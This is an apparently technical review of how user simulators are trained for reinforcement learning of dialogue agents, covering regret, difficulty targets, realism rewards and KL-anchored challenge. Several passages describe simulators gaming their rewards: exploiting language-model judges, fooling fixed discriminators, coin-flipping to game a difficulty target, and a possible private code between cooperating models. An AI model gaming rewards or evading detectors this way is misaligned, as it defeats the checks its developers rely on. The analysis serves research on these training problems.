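In theory, regret compares the learner with the best possible agent for the task. PAIRED uses the second agent as a stand-in and trains it, like the designer, to make regret as large as possible. The learner trains to make it small. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the possibilities look like this:

| Task | Second agent | Learner | Adversarial reward | Regret |
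|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but too hard for the learner | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Easy for both | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

An adversarial reward gives the designer as much for an impossible task as for a hard one that the learner fails. Regret, which is a second agent's score minus the learner's, gives the designer nothing for an impossible task because both agents fail. If faster solutions also score higher, the designer gets the most reward for the easiest task that the learner still fails, which is a sensible one to learn next.

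Dennis and colleagues tested this in grid mazes. The designer placed the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point, and the agents could see only nearby squares. They compared PAIRED with random placement and with a pure adversary, which was the same system without the second agent. The agents then had to solve harder mazes that people had designed:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Pure adversary | Random placement |
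|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues limited the strength of the pushes at first and raised the limit over 300 rounds of training. Once the pure adversary could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training, but PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

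The idea would need changes to work in conversation. Both agents in PAIRED enter the same maze, but a user simulator chooses each reply after reading what the agent wrote. It could learn to tell the two agents apart by their style, then help the second agent and refuse to help the learner. That would maximize regret but give the learner no useful practice. The simulator and second agent also share a reward, so they could develop the kind of private code that cooperative training allows. One precaution would be to use regret only for choosing the task and user profile, since that choice comes before either agent writes anything.

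A hint can replace the second agent. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes training environments as programs, with a hint for each. The same model then attempts every environment with and without the hint, and the regret is the difference in average score. For Yusuf's task, the hint might be that the customer has a second item to exchange. If the agent succeeds only with this hint, the task is hard but possible. If the customer won't let anyone find his account, the hint makes no difference and the regret is zero.

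SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning, science and coding benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. A version that generated tool-use tasks raised the model's τ²-bench average from 49.0% to 52.6%. But regret made up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% came from a difficulty target that gave its full reward when the agent succeeded between 40% and 60% of the time. SPADE kept the two combined when it compared rewards, so the gains can't be credited to regret alone. The regret estimates were also unreliable for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, staying below zero for long stretches because the hints sometimes misled the agent.

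### Aiming for a 50% success rate

A difficulty target is easier to compute because it only requires counting how often the agent succeeds. The best evidence for it comes from *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), which examined the methods that followed PAIRED in maze and robot-navigation tasks. These methods dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the learner's own scores and predictions. In robot navigation, the two most common estimates tracked the learner's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

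Rutherford and colleagues instead generated levels at random and chose those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This beat the existing methods in four environments. The result isn't evidence against true regret, which worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it. It is also weak evidence of how a difficulty target behaves as a training reward, because no model was learning to generate levels with higher p(1 − p).

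Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, did train the generator. Their task-writing model received:

generator reward = exp(−β · (p̂ − 0.5)²)

Here p̂ is the agent's measured success rate on a batch of tasks, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from one half. The agent's success rate on generated tasks started at 13.8%, then stayed at roughly 40% to 60% for most of training. Its final validation score was 12.3% higher than that of an agent whose task generator produced new tasks but was not trained.

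Guo and colleagues justify the target by showing that the expected squared size of the agent's training update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so it peaks when p is one half, as GRPO's advantages do. But a large update can still fail to improve the agent. This risk was limited in GenEnv because the generator wrote tasks with reference answers and did not decide during a conversation whether the agent had succeeded, which a simulated user often does.

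### SEAD: choosing the customer but not the replies

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SEAD*, brought a difficulty target to sales calls at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. The agent phones restaurant owners and tries to persuade them to join a promotion. SEAD divides the simulated owner into two parts:

- **The profile controller** decides who answers the phone. It sets the owner's cooperation at one of five levels, emotion at one of four and trust at one of six, which gives 120 starting states. It also adds habits such as asking whether the caller is an AI, worrying about the cost or losing attention. These come from a library based on more than 100,000 real conversations.
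- **The role-play model** plays that owner. It is a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that receives no further training. It adjusts the owner's mood and trust as the call goes on, and decides whether to agree.

A call ends when the owner agrees or refuses, or after 15 turns. The agent, which starts from the same 14-billion-parameter model, earns 1 for an agreement and 0 for anything else. The controller then calculates the completion rate (CR) for each starting state and chooses the next owners by a fixed rule:

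**probability of choosing a profile ∝ 1 − |CR − 0.5|**

In SEAD, therefore, only the choice of customers co-evolves with the agent. As the agent learns to persuade one kind of customer, the controller sends fewer of that kind and more of the kinds the agent persuades about half the time. The controller can't affect a call once it has begun.

The trained agent completed 52.0% of calls, compared with 38.7% for the same model before training and 44.2% for GPT-4o, which had careful instructions but no practice with these simulated owners. Dai and colleagues also used the role-play model to judge which calls succeeded, and they report no test with real restaurant owners.

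The sampling rule favors ideal profiles only weakly. An ideal profile, with a completion rate of 50%, gets a weight of 1, while an impossible profile gets 1 − |0 − 0.5| = 0.5, as does an owner who always agrees. The controller therefore chooses an owner of either kind half as often as an ideal one. If 40 of the 120 states were ideal, 40 were impossible and 40 were already mastered, half of all calls would go to owners from whom the agent learned nothing, compared with two-thirds if the controller chose at random.

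A rule proportional to CR(1 − CR) would never select owners with a CR of 0 or 1, so the controller could not detect that an impossible owner had become persuadable or that the agent had forgotten how to handle an easy one. Some repeat visits are worth making, though probably not this many.

The ablation suggests that adjusting the difficulty mattered less than the rest of the training:

| Training set-up | Completion rate |
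|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% |
| Fixed role-play model, no profile controller | 47.7% |
| Adds structured profiles | 50.2% |
| Adds adaptive difficulty (full SEAD) | 52.0% |

Of the 13.3-point improvement, 9.0 points came from ordinary training with a frozen simulated owner and 1.8 from adapting the difficulty. A sharper sampling rule might have had a larger effect.

### The coin-flipping user

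Dai and colleagues left the role-play model untrained because, they argue, training would push it to hold the success rate near 50% by accepting or refusing regardless of what the agent did.

For example, suppose the simulated owner flips a coin before picking up the phone, then agrees at the end of the call if it landed heads and refuses if it landed tails. Every agent, good or bad, then has exactly a 50% chance of success, so the difficulty reward 4p(1 − p) equals 1, its maximum.

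Meanwhile, the agent's updates look healthy. In a group of eight calls with four successes, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so training strengthens whatever the agent happened to say in the successful calls. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on what the agent says, these updates are pure noise and cancel out on average. In this respect the coin-flipper is worse than the owner who always refuses, who leaves the agent unchanged.

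The difficulty target fails here because p(1 − p) is the total variance of the outcome, and only part of that variance may depend on the agent:

p(1 − p) = variance due to what the agent does + variance due to everything else

In the next table, the agent explains the cost of the promotion in half of its calls:

| Simulated owner | Success rate | Total variance | Part due to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
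| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Agrees 90% of the time if the agent explains the cost, and 10% if not | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Agrees only if the agent explains the cost | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three owners earn the same difficulty reward, but the agent can't learn anything from the first.

The same problem arises even when no simulator is trying to meet a target. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) point out that a Minecraft player can collect jungle wood only after starting in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect player succeeds 20% of the time, so the task always looks hard but learnable. They therefore chose tasks by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate. A coin-flipping owner scores zero on this measure, apart from sampling noise, because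 the success rate never changes. But a simulator trained on learning progress could create the appearance of it by agreeing slightly more often each week, whatever the agent said. Kanitscheider and colleagues didn't face this problem because their tasks were fixed.

Regret handles the coin-flipper better because a strong agent and a weak one both succeed half the time, so the difference between them is zero. But to reduce noise, PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting the learner's average score from the second agent's best score over several attempts. With four attempts, at least one succeeds about 94% of the time, so the estimate would average about 0.44 when the true regret is zero. Comparing the two agents' average scores removes this bias.

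In one run, Dai and colleagues trained the role-play model alongside the agent, without the profile controller, and the agent completed only 35.2% of calls. That was 12.5 points lower than the 47.7% it completed with a fixed role-play model, also without the controller. The trained model scored 3.3 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 4.7 for the fixed model in full SEAD. Dai and colleagues describe the trained model's behaviour as extreme, with arbitrary acceptances and hang-ups.

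This is good evidence that training the user on call outcomes can do damage, but weaker evidence for the coin-flip explanation. Dai and colleagues don't give the trained model's exact reward. They predict that it will force success rates towards 50%, which suggests a difficulty target. But they also call the run adversarial, and a purely adversarial user should drift towards refusing everyone. They don't measure whether the user's decisions depended on the agent. A direct test would pair the trained user with a strong agent and a weak one, and compare how often it agreed. They also describe no KL penalty or other realism anchor for the trained user, so the result counts against training a user on outcomes alone.

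## Rewarding the simulator for behaving like a real user

The agent will eventually work for people, which is a good reason to train it with a simulator that behaves like them. Difficult customers would then appear in training about as often as they will in service, and nobody would have to decide how difficult to make the conversations. A pure realism reward also sets *a* to zero in the general formula, so the simulator's reward doesn't depend on the agent's success or failure. This removes the incentive to develop a greeting code, refuse to identify itself or flip a coin.

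A simple bound makes the argument more precise. Let P be the distribution of conversations that an agent has with the simulator, and Q the distribution it would have with real users. Because every conversation scores between 0 and 1:

|success with the simulator − success with people| ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of conversations. If the KL divergence over whole conversations is 0.02, the two success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Unlike a cooperative reward, a KL divergence this low guarantees that an agent that improves by 30 points with the simulator improves by at least 10 with people, provided the simulator is just as realistic with the improved agent.

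Likeness to real users is hard to measure because no program can read it from a shop's database. Developers have tried three training signals: real users' words, judgments from a general-purpose language model, and judgments from a discriminator built for the purpose. Like the *MIMESIS* researchers, the developers of the simulators below trained them separately instead of co-evolving them with an agent.

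### Imitating the user's side of the conversation

A language model that is only prompted to play a user tends to keep the habits of an assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM-8B, to predict the user's messages in 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. For each prediction, the model received the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. After the assistant's last reply, it was trained to predict a marker that ends the conversation.

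They started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. Starting from an assistant gave worse predictions of what users wrote, and a larger assistant was a worse starting point than a smaller one.

UserLM-8B sounds much more like a person than prompted assistants do. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave its opening messages an average human-likeness score of 80%, compared with 90% for real users and 0–3% for prompted assistants. UserLM-8B also stayed in its role more reliably than GPT-4o. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 61% of the time, while UserLM-8B did so about 6% of the time.

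It is less reliable at following an assigned task. Naous and colleagues had it bring 65 maths and programming problems to a GPT-4o agent. In 43.8% of cases, it added demands that were not in the task, compared with 1.1% when GPT-4o played the user. Some were example test cases, and others were naming rules, such as calling the function "rabbit".

The training data explains much of this. The summaries leave out details on purpose, because a simulator that receives every detail tends to repeat its instructions. But the real messages contain those details, so the model learns to invent its own. That does little harm in open-ended chat. In τ-bench, however, only one final state of the database is correct, so if the simulator playing Yusuf Rossi adds that his keyboard must also be wireless, the task becomes impossible to score.

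The agent solved 57.4% of the problems when UserLM-8B simulated the user and 74.6% when GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues attribute the gap to UserLM-8B's more realistic behaviour. But some of the gap may exist because UserLM-8B left out more of the information the agent needed to solve the problems. It conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o.

### Asking a language model which reply is human

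Imitation compares the simulator with the one reply that a person happened to give, although the same person could have said many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a reply for being hard to tell from a human one, whatever its content. Their method, Turing-RL, starts with an 8-billion-parameter model that has already imitated real users. For each message, a much larger language model acts as judge. It receives the real user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates which of them the person wrote. A score *s* of 1 means that the real reply is clearly the human one, 4 means that the judge can't tell, and 7 means that the simulated reply seems clearly human. The reward is:

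**simulator reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6**

A reply that leaves the judge undecided earns 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The reward is capped because a reply that looks far more human than a real human's has probably exploited the judge, which Wang and colleagues saw happen in early runs. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real user's.

They compared this reward with two others, using the same starting model. A similarity reward paid the simulator for making the same points as the real reply. A log-probability reward had the simulator reason privately first, then paid it according to how likely it considered each token of the real reply:

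log-probability reward = (1 / length of the real reply) · log p(real reply | context, user, reasoning)

A different judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated Turing-RL's replies the most human-like on both chat conversations and Reddit discussions. Those replies matched the content of the real ones about as well as the similarity-trained simulator's did. The simulator trained with the log-probability reward did worse than both, although Wang and colleagues had dropped the original version's imitation term because it made their training less stable.

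They then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply from pairs. The table gives the share of choices that went to the simulated reply, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | .49 ± .061 | .41 ± .045 |
| Similarity reward | .50 ± .055 | .52 ± .049 |
| Turing reward | **.57 ± .050** | .50 ± .051 |

Wang and colleagues treat a higher win rate as better, but a perfect copy of human behaviour would score .50. On chat, imitation alone had already reached that level. The .57 means people found the simulated replies more convincing than the real ones, the kind of excess the cap was supposed to limit. The Reddit result is better evidence of progress, since the win rate rose from .41 to .50, but the similarity reward did just as well there. The test also covered only single replies, and a simulator can write a convincing message at every turn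 and still behave oddly over a whole conversation.

### How simulators exploit a judge

Other attempts to train against a judge have gone worse. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) found that the judge's scores rose throughout training while the model got worse at predicting what people said. Its replies became long and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations and tangents. Letting the model reason before replying made this happen faster, because it used the reasoning to satisfy the judge's criteria. Rewarding the log-probability of real replies instead raised the average log-probability per token from −3.56 for the original model to −1.24, at least as good as training by imitation.

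That judge mainly scored similarity in meaning, so the result is weaker evidence against a judge that looks for signs of a machine. But *Echo-N1* (2025) describes the same problem with such a judge. Its developers wanted a chatbot to sound more human and used a language model's answer to "human or machine?" as the reward. The reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange text that the judge classified as human. The developers replaced the judge with one they had trained themselves.

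Turing-RL probably avoided the worst of this because its judge was large and was given both a real reply for comparison and information about how the user normally wrote. The cap and the length penalty would have helped too. But the main test of its success used another language model, with nearly the same question the judge was given, and the two models may miss the same flaws.

A judge that looks at one reply at a time also can't detect what the simulator never does. The earlier simulator that always names both items at once, when only half of real customers do, could get a perfect score on every message, because a real customer might write any of them. The log-probability it assigns to real replies would reveal the problem, because it would be very low for customers who don't name both items at once.

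### Training a discriminator alongside the simulator

A discriminator that learns from the simulator's current output can correct this. If it sees equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, the best possible discriminator gives behaviour *x* this probability of being real:

D(x) = human probability of x / (human probability of x + simulator's probability of x)

If the simulator always names both items at once, D is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one-third, for that behaviour and 1 for mentioning the second item later. The simulator therefore earns more by mentioning the second item later, and the incentive disappears once it does so half the time. This works only if the discriminator keeps learning. If the developer froze it while D had these values, the simulator would keep shifting towards the later mention until it never named both items at once.

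Researchers call this adversarial training, after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes and another, the discriminator, learns to detect them. In the previous section, "adversarial" meant that the simulator competed against the agent, and RL-ADA's bank customer earned its reward when the agent failed. Here the simulator competes against the discriminator, and its reward doesn't depend on how the agent does, so it can learn to be a pleasant customer if real customers are pleasant.

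*Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation* (Keizer, Dockes and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use the method for a simulated user in dialogue. The researchers trained small simulators on restaurant searches, then froze them and trained agents against each one. Agents from the best GAN-trained simulator succeeded in 82.9% of conversations across a range of simulated users, compared with 74.6% for agents from the best imitation-trained one. Nearly all of that gap came from tests against a single rule-based user. With people, the agents' success rates were 88.2% and 86.6% respectively, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

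The GAN-trained simulator also matched the recorded dialogues less closely than the imitator, but its behaviour was more varied. Any benefit to the agent may therefore have come more from variety than from realism.

### DIAL: three rounds on mental-health conversations

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, applied the idea to a large language model. Their simulator plays users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A 70-billion-parameter model first imitated users in 160,000 real sessions, then went through three rounds of a method called DIAL:

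1. The simulator produces new sessions, and a fresh discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.
2. After each user message, the discriminator gives the probability *p* that the session is real. The message's reward is the change it causes in the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The method pairs a good alternative with a bad one, and keeps the pair only if the first makes the session look more real and the second less.
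4. The simulator learns to prefer the better reply in each pair, through a method called direct preference optimization.

Zhu and colleagues chose fixed pairs over ordinary reinforcement learning because a simulator that keeps optimising against one discriminator will find its weaknesses. With fixed pairs, each discriminator influences only a limited amount of training before a new one replaces it.

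The first benefit of adversarial training was more varied language. Imitation had taught the simulator to favor common phrasings over rare ones. As the training set grew from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions, the share of distinct word pairs in a session fell from 78% to 73%, compared with 86% for real users. After three adversarial rounds, it rose to 84%.

The simulator also became better at predicting which versions of the chatbot have problems. GPT-5 searched real and simulated sessions for issues such as dismissive replies, invented memories and circular conversations. Across 14 versions, the correlation between the simulated and real issue rates was .53 after imitation, .82 after the second adversarial round and .78 after the third. These figures are imprecise because there were only 14 versions. The 95% interval is about 0 to .83 for the correlation of .53, and about .51 to .94 for the correlation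 of .82. The mix of issues also moved closer to the real one, as KL divergence fell from 0.67 to 0.15.

The discriminator's accuracy was about 53% after the first user message, but 87–90% by the twenty-fifth and 74–77% overall, so the claim that it ended up close to guessing is too generous. The rise makes sense because repeated phrases and odd changes of subject become visible only over many messages. It also means that the simulator is least realistic in long sessions, where the chatbot has the most chances to go wrong.

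A simulator can predict problems well without helping to fix them. The company fine-tuned three chatbots on problem conversations that the simulator had generated, hoping to reduce their issue rates. With real users, the rate rose significantly for one chatbot, from 2.71% to 3.56%, and did not change significantly for the other two. Tests with the imitation-only simulator showed a rise for all three, which was at least a useful warning.

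### UserLM-2.0: realism with a task to finish

UserLM-8B's wandering and the exploitation of judges come together in Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, is an 8-billion-parameter model that first imitates WildChat users and then trains with GRPO on whole conversations:

**simulator reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)**

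- **Quality** is 1 or 0. It is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's part.
- **Coverage** is the share of the user's sub-goals that come up in the conversation, according to a language-model judge. The judge has a more detailed description of the task than the simulator does, so paraphrasing the instructions isn't enough for full coverage.
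- **Naturalness** is 1 if a discriminator gives the user's messages more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise.
- **Termination** is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after covering everything, −0.2 if the user ends it too early, and 0 if the user never ends it.

Suppose that Yusuf's two exchanges count as two sub-goals, and that the discriminator recognises polished, exhaustive messages as simulated:

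| What the simulated user does | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both exchanges in his own words, then leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | **2.2** |
| Forgets the thermostat and leaves | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Lists everything in one polished message, then leaves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Copies out his instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

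This reward does not depend on the agent's success. Coverage measures only whether the user said what he came to say, so a customer who explains himself properly to an incompetent agent still gets the full score.

In early experiments, the simulator learned to fool a fixed discriminator within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new training data comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in the run, which should make it harder for the simulator to fool it again with a method it used before.

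The test covered 2,000 tasks. A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the sub-goals and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator, and 80.2% for real users. The gap between UserLM-2.0 and real users widened with the number of sub-goals. UserLM-2.0's rate of valid conversations fell from 91% on tasks with one sub-goal to 13% on tasks with seven.

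Only part of the gain over earlier simulators came from the new reward. The imitation-only version of UserLM-2.0 already reached 27.8%, and reinforcement learning added 18.4 points, mostly by keeping the simulator on task. Detectors gave conflicting results on whether it also made the simulator more natural. Pangram's average score rose from 50.7 to 59.2, but a discriminator trained specifically to spot each simulator gave the imitation-only version an average of 25.3 and the final version only 9.4, compared with 96.4 for real users. The final simulator can get past the discriminators it trained against and still have habits that a newly trained one can detect.

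The comparison between naturalness rewards is the most useful result for anyone designing a simulator. Gul and colleagues kept the rest of the reward and changed only this part:

| Naturalness reward | Seems human to at least one detector | Pangram score | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 34.4 | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 10.1 | 7.8% |
| Judge rates naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 13.1 | 10.5% |
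| Judge picks the real conversation from a pair | 24.5% | 23.1 | 7.0% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | **71.8%** | **59.2** | **46.2%** |

A poor naturalness reward was worse than none, because it directly rewarded the simulator for any habits that the judge or the fixed discriminator wrongly scored as human. Without a naturalness reward, the simulator drifted from its imitation training only as far as the other rewards pushed it. Two of the three detectors in this test resemble the retrained discriminator, which could favour that method, but the third, Pangram, was not used in training and ranks the five in the same order.

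The second judge in the table, which compares a simulated conversation with a real one, is similar to Turing-RL's, but it failed here. It had 9 billion parameters, compared with 397 billion for Turing-RL's, and could pick the real conversation only 71% of the time. It also judged whole conversations instead of single replies. Nobody has tested Turing-RL's simulator against a discriminator trained to detect it, so it isn't clear whether a larger judge solves the problem or only makes it harder to detect.

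The discriminator in UserLM-2.0 also reads only the user's messages. When Gul and colleagues included the assistant's messages, it could identify every simulated conversation from the assistant's style, because the real conversations involved different assistants. Without the assistant's messages, however, the discriminator can't detect a reply that doesn't fit, such as a natural-sounding remark about the weather when the agent has asked for an email address. This is a serious gap for training, because the agent needs to learn from how users react to it. The experiments also used a single assistant model and ordinary chat, without tools or a database.

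### The customers who rarely call

The main objection to a pure realism reward is that it doesn't reward the simulator for finding the agent's weaknesses. If 1% of customers change their address halfway through an order, a realistic simulator will play such a customer in about one in a hundred conversations, even if the agent fails every time. The other ninety-nine conversations also become less useful as the agent improves, because more GRPO groups contain no failure to learn from.

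Defenders of realism can reply that a customer can be both difficult and realistic. A developer can choose which kinds of customers call based on what the agent needs to practise, and still require each one to behave as that kind of person would. SEAD's profile controller chose restaurant owners this way, although SEAD's role-play model was never trained for realism. If the developer raises the share of customers changing their address from 1% to 20%, the agent gets twenty times as much practice with them. To estimate the success rate with the normal mix of customers, the developer weights each address-change conversation by 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 and every other conversation by 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24.

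The discriminator needs the same correction and must compare each simulated address-changer with real address-changers. If it compared this altered mix with ordinary customers, it would learn that address-changers are usually simulated. By the formula above, it would give them a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, of being real, and the simulator would learn to stop playing them.

That requires enough real examples, and someone has to recognise them as a group. The collection behind UserLM-2.0 has 199,249 conversations. In a collection that size, a type of user who makes up 1% of the total would appear about 2,000 times, but one who makes up 1 in 100,000 would appear about twice, which is too few to learn from. Sampling also can't produce a difficulty that no recorded user has caused, whereas a simulator rewarded for the agent's failures might find one.

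## Combining challenge with a limit on unrealistic behaviour

A realistic simulator seldom plays the customers who cause an agent to fail, and an adversarial one drifts towards playing customers nobody could serve. One compromise is to reward the simulator for the agent's failures while limiting how strangely it can behave. The limit can be a KL penalty, which reduces the simulator's reward more for behaviour that is rarer among people, or a validity constraint, which excludes conversations that break a rule.

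### The best simulator under a KL penalty

Let p(x) be the human model's probability of some behaviour x, q(x) the simulator's probability of it, and r(x) the chance that the agent fails when the user does x. The simulator is trained to maximise:

Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

This is the general formula with a = −1 and b = 0, apart from a constant. To find the best q, define a new distribution:

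**q\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z**, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Substituting q\* into the objective turns it into:

β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the simulator. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q\*. The best simulator is therefore q\*, which is found by multiplying the human probability of each behaviour by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

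Suppose that when the agent asks for details, 70% of people answer fully, 25% answer partly and 5% refuse. The agent fails 10%, 40% and 100% of the time with these customers, so it fails 22% of the time overall. These numbers are invented, but the rest of the table follows from the formula:

| β | Answers fully | Answers partly | Refuses | Agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 25% | 5% | 22% |
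| 1 | 60% | 29% | 11% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 31% | 21% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1% | 99% | 99% |

The penalty discourages refusal without forbidding it. A simulator that always refuses incurs a penalty of about 3β, because log(1/0.05) is about 3, but it also raises the agent's failure rate from 22% to 100%. When β is below about 0.26, it therefore scores better than a simulator that copies people.

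The mix of customers is very sensitive to β because the formula multiplies the ratio of refusals to full answers by exp(0.9/β), which is 6 at β = 0.5, 37 at 0.25 and about 8,100 at 0.1. The agent could learn most from customers who answer partly, but no value of β raises their share above about 31%. Below the β that gives this maximum, refusals increasingly replace partial answers.

β is harder to set when training with GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation but usually doesn't rescale the KL penalty. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward can't exceed 0.5, so a penalty weight of 0.5 acts like a β of at most 0.25. A developer who chose 0.5 from the table, expecting 21% refusals, would get at least 54%.

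The best simulator also changes as the agent improves. If the agent learns to handle partial answers as well as full ones, its failure rate on partial answers drops to 10%. At β = 0.5, the best simulator then gives partial answers 20% of the time instead of 31%. Its refusals rise from 21% to 24% because the agent has improved at everything else.

In a long conversation, the first refusal adds a larger penalty than later ones. After a user withholds an email address, a good human model assigns a high probability to the same user withholding a zip code. If that probability is 80%, the second refusal adds only about 0.2β to the penalty, compared with 3β for the first.

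### Human-anchored play in Diplomacy

The fullest tests of human-anchored objectives come from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Only one player can win, but each needs support from others to do it. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced piKL, a method that chooses moves by weighing their expected value against a KL penalty for departing from a model that imitates human play. With a penalty weight of 0.1, piKL predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitation model and scored much higher in play. With a weight of 0.001, it was still stronger and more human-like than search without a penalty.

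*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds piKL into self-play, where an agent trains in games against copies of itself. As the search converges, the rule by which its agent, Diplodocus, chooses moves approaches the formula for q\*, where r is the expected value of a move and β is the penalty weight. The paper also replaces the single weight with a range, so that during planning Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types, some close to the human model and others more ruthless. Diplodocus itself plays with a very weak penalty.

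Two tests compared two versions of Diplodocus with agents trained in other ways. The first used a mixed population of game-playing programs. In the second, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. An average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Score with other programs | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 28% | 27% ± 4 |
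| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range of anchor weights | 29% | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Games against fixed imitations of people | 18% | 23% ± 4 |
| DNVI | Self-play that starts from human imitation, with no anchor | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% | 13% ± 3 |

The two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. DNVI's low score suggests that starting from human data isn't enough. Both DNVI and DORA moved away from human play as they trained.

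BRBot is the closest match to an agent trained with a frozen, realistic user simulator. Diplodocus clearly beat it in games between programs, which supports training with partners that improve while staying close to human play. In games with people, the difference between the two agents was within the margin of error.

### Human-anchored driving

Driving simulators have a similar problem, because cars that train only with copies of themselves can develop habits that no human driver has. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) adds a small KL penalty to self-play for departing from a model of human driving, which was trained on just 30 minutes of recorded driving. Each car earns a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise.

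They tested the cars on 10,000 unseen traffic scenes. In one test, the same model drove every car. In the other, it drove one car while the rest replayed recordings of human drivers:

| Training | Reached goal, same model | Collided, same model | Reached goal, human recordings | Collided, human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play, human anchor | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |
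| Human recordings, human anchor | 76.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% | 11.4% |
| Imitation only | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |

The anchor made little difference when the cars drove with copies of themselves, but it nearly halved collisions with the recorded drivers. Training directly with the recordings reduced collisions further, but fewer cars reached their goals. The recorded drivers can't brake or swerve in response to the cars, so this test is an imperfect substitute for driving with people, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge.

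Their penalty also reverses the usual order of the KL term, using KL(human ‖ policy). This grows when the policy drops something people do, so it protects ordinary behaviour better than it limits strange behaviour. In the customer example, the reversed penalty with a weight of 0.1 would keep full answers at 8% instead of 0.2%, but 88% of customers would still refuse. With a weight of 0.5, refusals would fall to 44%, still about twice the share under the usual order.

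*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger model of human driving, both for a KL penalty in the usual order and to reward likely human actions. On a Waymo benchmark for realistic traffic, its cars scored 0.741, compared with 0.716 for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method and 0.710 for self-play without an anchor. The larger human-driving model scored 0.766 by itself but ran about ten times slower.

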